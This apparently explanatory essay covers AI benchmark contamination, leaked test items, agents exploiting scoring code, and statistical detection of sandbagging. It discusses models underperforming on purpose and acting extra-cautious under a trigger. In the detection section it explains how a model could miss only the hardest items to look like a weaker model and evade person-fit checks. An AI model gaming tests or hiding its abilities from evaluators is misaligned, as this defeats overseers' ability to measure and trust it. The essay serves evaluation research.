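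Two versions of Llama 4 ranked far apart on LMArena. Meta promoted a second-place ranking for an experimental chat version that it had not released. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked around 32nd. LMArena said that Meta had not followed its policy as intended, and LMArena updated its rules.

LMArena's objection to the training experiment is reasonable, because an AI judge's preferences may differ from people's. Its defence of private testing is weaker, because equal permission to submit versions doesn't give developers equal chances if only the largest can afford to build dozens of them. Publishing the score of every version tested would let readers judge how much of a lead came from picking the best-scoring one.

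## Leaked items, trained-for tests and low effort

Picking the best of 27 private versions is a fairly mild way to inflate a score. A model may have seen the test items in training, or its developer may have trained it on the program that generates them. An agent may find the answers or the scoring code during the test. A model may also use less than its full ability, which usually lowers its score, while the other problems raise it. The table shows which test designs each problem threatens most.

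| Problem | Designs most at risk | Designs less at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the item | Fixed benchmarks, adaptive item banks, old items kept for linking | Newly collected or freshly generated items |
| The developer trained the model on the template or generator | Generated tasks, tests with a well-known format | Unsolved problems, tests with varied formats |
| The agent reached the answer or scoring code during the test | Open-ended environments and other agent tasks | Questions answered without tools |
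| The model held back | Any test meant to show that a model lacks a skill | None |

### The GRE questions that Kaplan memorised

Adaptive tests are unusually easy to leak because the software keeps choosing the same few items. If every test starts by assuming average ability, everyone first gets the item that is most informative at that level.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American test maker, ran into this problem with the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which graduate schools use for admissions. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that ETS gave the paper version four times a year, with new questions each time. It gave the adaptive computer version almost every day and did not completely change the questions from one day to the next. "We don't have an infinite supply of questions," said Nancy Cole, the president of ETS.

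In the second half of 1994, 22 employees of the test-preparation company Kaplan took the computer version and memorised as many questions as they could. In the resulting lawsuit, *Educational Testing Service, et al. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educational Center, Ltd*, Judge Motz (1997) wrote that they had proved that questions came up often enough for test takers to memorise them and pass them on. The Daily Bruin (1995), a student newspaper, reported that they had recreated 75% of the questions. According to *ETS and Test Cheating* by FairTest, which campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, Kaplan showed ETS portions of 200 questions. Cole later admitted that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage.

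ETS suspended the computer test for a week and sued Kaplan. It also promised more item pools and hundreds of extra questions, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995). *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorise ETS questions again.

If each candidate has a probability *r* of seeing an item, the chance that at least one of 22 candidates sees it is 1 − (1 − *r*)²². This is 99.8% for an item that a quarter of candidates see and 90% for one that a tenth see.

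### Limiting how often each item appears

Test makers call the share of test takers who see an item its exposure rate. The Sympson–Hetter method, which dates from 1985, keeps this rate below a chosen limit *r*. It gives each item a probability *k* that the software will actually present the item after selecting it:

P(presented) = *k* × P(selected)

Test makers find the values of *k* by simulation before the test opens:

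1. They set every *k* to 1 and simulate the test for thousands of artificial test takers.
2. They record how often the software selects each item.
3. If it selects an item more often than *r*, they set that item's *k* to *r* / P(selected). Otherwise *k* is 1.
4. They repeat the simulation with the new values, because holding back popular items makes the software select others more often. They stop when no item noticeably exceeds the limit.

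Each time the software selects an item in the real test, it presents that item with probability *k*. Otherwise it sets the item aside for that test taker and tries the next most informative one.

Suppose the four best opening items all have difficulty 0, every test taker starts with an ability estimate of 0, and the limit is 25%. In the first simulation, the software always selects item A, so A's *k* falls to 0.25. In the next one, B exceeds the limit, and then C does. The values of *k* settle as follows.

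| Item | Discrimination | Information | How often selected | *k* | How often presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.25 | 25% |
| B | 1.8 | 0.81 | 75% | 0.33 | 25% |
| C | 1.6 | 0.64 | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| D | 1.4 | 0.49 | 25% | 1.00 | 25% |

Without the limit, everyone would get item A first, and it would supply 1.00 units of information. The limit lowers the average information from the opening item to 0.735 units. If it reduced the information from every later item by the same share, the test would need 36% more items to reach the same precision.

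A 25% exposure limit would hardly have slowed Kaplan down. To keep 22 memorisers from seeing more than about 36% of the items, a test would have to show each item to at most 2% of test-takers. A 30-item test would then need a bank of at least 1,500 items. Exposure control slows leaks, but test makers still have to replace items eventually.

ATLAS controls exposure more simply, by choosing at random among the five most informative items. This needs no simulation but doesn't guarantee a limit on exposure. *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model* describes another procedure that applies limits similar to Sympson–Hetter's without a preliminary simulation and uses almost the whole item bank.

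For AI tests, the exposure rate that matters is how often each developer sees an item. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question. An adaptive test of several similar models from one company would send that company many of the same items, and its next model would probably get some of them too.

### How much memorised items raise scores

One way to measure the effect of a leak is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new word problems. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 of the old problems and 4.36 of the new ones, so the new ones were probably no harder.

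Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and most of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them. The frontier models of the time did about as well on both sets. Their developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data, or the models may have been good enough not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. If they are right, leaks matter most on items a model couldn't otherwise solve, which are also the items evaluators need to measure the best models.

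Researchers can also leak a test on purpose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to scores, but at around 100 copies scores rose sharply. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero.

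Another experiment found that rewriting items is a weaker defence than this suggests. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with a value to fill in from four options. Nothing in a task reveals which value is right, so a model that hasn't seen the answer can only guess. Singh gave one copy of a model the answers to half of the tasks and another copy the answers to the rest, then compared the two copies on every task.

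Across two models and two programming languages, having seen the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gain was almost the same after Singh paraphrased the tasks, and still 2.8 to 5.6 points after the names and structure of the data were changed.

In the MATH experiment, the models had to reproduce a worked solution, and changing the wording was enough to disrupt their recall. In Singh's experiment, the models had to link a short code to a value, and that link stayed the same in every version. Rewriting may therefore protect a reasoning problem better than a factual question, whose answer doesn't change with the wording. The MATH models were also tiny (at most 344 million parameters), so larger models might transfer more of what they memorise.

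### A model that recites its tests

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found much larger leaks in base models, which are language models before developers train them to follow instructions. The researchers gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the complete question and reference answer matched, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

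Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The researchers then marked every leaked item wrong, including those a model might have solved anyway. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models.

That change in ranking is less informative than it looks. We can calculate from the published scores how well ERNIE did on the items it did not reproduce.

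| Benchmark | Share reproduced | Original score | Score with leaked items marked wrong | Accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the items it had not recited. It may have been able to solve most of the leaked items anyway, or it may have memorised the other items too without writing them out. Its score without any leak is probably between 68.6% and 85.2%, and the study doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four. A newly written set of matching problems would give a better estimate. The study is still excellent evidence that these test items were in ERNIE's training data.

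### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from public software projects. A model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons why the company no longer reports scores on the benchmark.

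The first was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned, while others checked for extra features. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

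The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced details of some of the original fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many.

Leaked solutions and overly strict tests make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original repair can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

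OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of the 80.3% came from broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that a model could pass them with an incomplete repair.

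### When developers train on the generator

A model trained on a task generator may never have seen the items in its test, so searching its training data for copies may find nothing. Researchers train a model on some generators and test it on others to find out whether this training improves reasoning in general.

In *MindTopo*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with generated puzzles about mazes, knots and other spatial relations. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that can interpret images. For each of five reasoning tasks, they also trained a version on only the other four.

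| Task | Before training | After training that included the task | After training on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D maze | 9.2% | 10.1% | 8.2% |
| Knots | 11.2% | 42.7% | 15.5% |
| Assembly | 32.1% | 38.5% | 31.3% |
| Beads | 9.3% | 34.7% | 26.5% |
| Sheep in a pen | 9.4% | 25.3% | 8.9% |
| Average | 14.2% | 30.3% | 18.1% |

Training that included the task raised the average score by 16 points, while training on the other tasks raised it by 4. About nine-tenths of that 4-point gain came from the bead task. Scores on the trained tasks alone would greatly overstate how much the model's spatial reasoning had improved.

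Stojanovski and colleagues got more encouraging results with Reasoning Gym's text puzzles. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on several tasks from one category and tested it on a different task from the same category. Accuracy rose by 2 to 12 points. Some gains across categories were larger. For example, training on algorithm puzzles raised accuracy on algebra by 29 points. But training on games lowered accuracy on ARC-style grid puzzles by 2 points.

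Training on the mathematical generators had mixed results on established mathematics tests. The Qwen model's MATH score rose by 9.7 points, far more than sampling error could explain. A Llama model's score rose by only 1.1 points, which could easily be chance, and neither model clearly improved on GSM8K.

The variety of training tasks seems to matter. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) reports that training on one kind of visual puzzle improved results on that kind but not on others, while training on a mixture improved results on every kind in it. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) expanded an existing collection of logic-puzzle generators. A model trained on the expanded set scored 0.9 to 5.5 points higher on four outside tests than one trained on about as many puzzles from the original set.

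Mastering a task generator does not reliably indicate broader improvement. *Reasoning Core* reports that when researchers trained a small model on one Reasoning Gym task at a time, the tasks with middling final scores transferred best to other tests, rather than the tasks the model had fully mastered.

Evaluators can check for this problem by keeping some generators secret. If a new model improves much more on the public generators than on secret ones of similar difficulty, its developer has probably trained it for the public ones. The secret generators need to produce different kinds of task from the public ones, because new numbers in a familiar template would not reveal the training.

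### Checking what agents did during a test

An agent that can run programs and search files may find a stored answer or change the code that calculates its score. Evaluators try to prevent this by keeping answers outside the agent's environment and grading the finished work in a separate environment. They also record the agent's commands, the files it opens and its network connections. A language model can then search these records for suspicious runs, such as one that gives a correct answer without any work to support it, and people can review the runs it flags.

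The records can also reveal what a model learned before the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used an AI judge to look for runs in which Kimi K3.1 Pro stated a requirement from the hidden tests that it had not been given. The judge flagged 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. One task was to write four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the exact range of notes that the hidden tests allowed for each voice.

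Music textbooks give typical ranges for each voice, so this example could be an educated guess. Changing the task is a stronger check. Schaeffer and Räuker (2026), whose audit the paper cites, edited a task to contradict a hidden rule. Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule, which is hard to explain as a guess about the new task.

A model can reason about how its work will be marked without cheating. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes 2,544 runs on biology tasks in which the model often referred to a "grader", even when there wasn't one. These references suggest heavy training on marked tasks, but they don't make a correct analysis wrong.

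Evaluators should decide before the test how to score runs in which an agent exploits the marking. If an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs but cheats in 10 of those 60, counting the 10 as failures gives a score of 50%, while excluding them gives 56%.

### Answer patterns that don't fit

Evaluators can sometimes detect leaked items or deliberate mistakes from the answers alone. Item response theory predicts that a model will get most easy items right and most hard ones wrong. A model that does the reverse is worth investigating, even if its total score is ordinary.

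Statistics that measure this are called person-fit statistics, because psychologists developed them for people. A common one adds up the log-likelihoods of the separate answers at the model's estimated ability. It then compares the total, ℓ, with the value that the response model predicts:

*l*_z = (ℓ − expected ℓ) / (standard deviation of ℓ)

Suppose a test has five easy items that a model should get right 90% of the time and five hard ones that it should get right 10% of the time. The expected ℓ is −3.25, with a standard deviation of 2.08. If the model solves all the easy items and none of the hard ones, ℓ is −1.05 and *l*_z is 1.1. If it misses two easy items and solves two hard ones, it still gets five right, but ℓ falls to −9.84 and *l*_z to −3.2. The model may have seen the two hard items before, or missed the two easy ones on purpose, but *l*_z would be the same in either case.

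This check works poorly with adaptive tests. When a model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, every pattern of right and wrong answers is equally likely, so none looks suspicious. Evaluators can restore the check by including some much easier and much harder items, but these add little information about ability.

### Detecting a model that changes its behaviour

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested whether person-fit statistics can detect sandbagging, which usually means deliberately doing worse on a test. The researchers had calibrated eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models, and for this experiment they used 196 harmful requests from one of these benchmarks, HarmBench. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models got this instruction for every request, while others had to follow it only for their weakest category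 of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

The instruction made the models refuse more often, which raised their safety scores. The experiment therefore tested whether the method could detect a model that was acting more safely than it normally would, not one that was hiding a dangerous skill.

The researchers set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. The statistic then caught 90% of the runs in which models were extra cautious about one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs in which models were cautious throughout, because such models look much like naturally strict ones.

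Comparing a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the consistently cautious runs. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of the runs of each type. But the comparison needs an earlier estimate from when the model was behaving normally, and a new model may not have one. The exact rates are also uncertain because each type had only about 30 runs.

Even with a good detection rate, the statistic raises many false alarms. If 5 of 100 models behave this way selectively and the statistic catches all of them, it will also flag about 10 of the other 95. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove that the model cheated.

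A model that failed convincingly would be harder to catch. Suppose a model can solve every item in a test but deliberately scores 70%. If it misses items at random, its errors will look odd because some will be on very easy items, but if it misses only the hardest 30%, it will look like an ordinary weaker model. This requires only a rough estimate of which items other models tend to get wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether the method would catch a model trained to evade it.

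Low effort matters most when a developer uses a low score to argue that a model isn't dangerous. A normal answer pattern doesn't show that the score reflects the model's full ability. Evaluators could look for evidence outside the test, such as much better results on related tasks. They could also briefly train the model on similar problems. A large jump in its score after very little training would suggest that the model already had the skill.

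### What private tests protect

Keeping test items private prevents developers from copying them from the web by accident and makes it harder to train on them on purpose. Developers can still train for a familiar format, and private tests have saturated about as fast as public ones. Privacy also doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting the scoring or a model from giving less than full effort.

Private items can also leak during testing. To test proprietary models, Zhang and colleagues had to send them the GSM1k problems through the companies' systems. They thought the companies probably wouldn't train on the problems, but held back some spare ones in case they did. Evaluators can avoid this risk with open-weight models by running them on their own computers.

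The main drawback of keeping a test secret is that outsiders can't find its mistakes. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro's public tasks because it had access to the reports, tests and original repairs. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole public set, in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. If the test had been fully private, only the organisers and people they trusted could have done these audits.

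Mistakes are common even in simple tests. When Zhang and colleagues had a second person solve each of their 2,108 draft problems, a third failed the check. They could discard those problems, but users of a private test have to trust that its makers were equally careful.

GSM1k's developers also promised to publish all the problems by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. This is a good compromise for most tests because the items stay private while evaluators need them, and other researchers can later check the answer keys and recalculate the old scores. The organisers need a replacement test by the time the old one is published. Items about dangerous skills may have to stay private permanently, so independent experts should check them before the results influence a decision to release a model.
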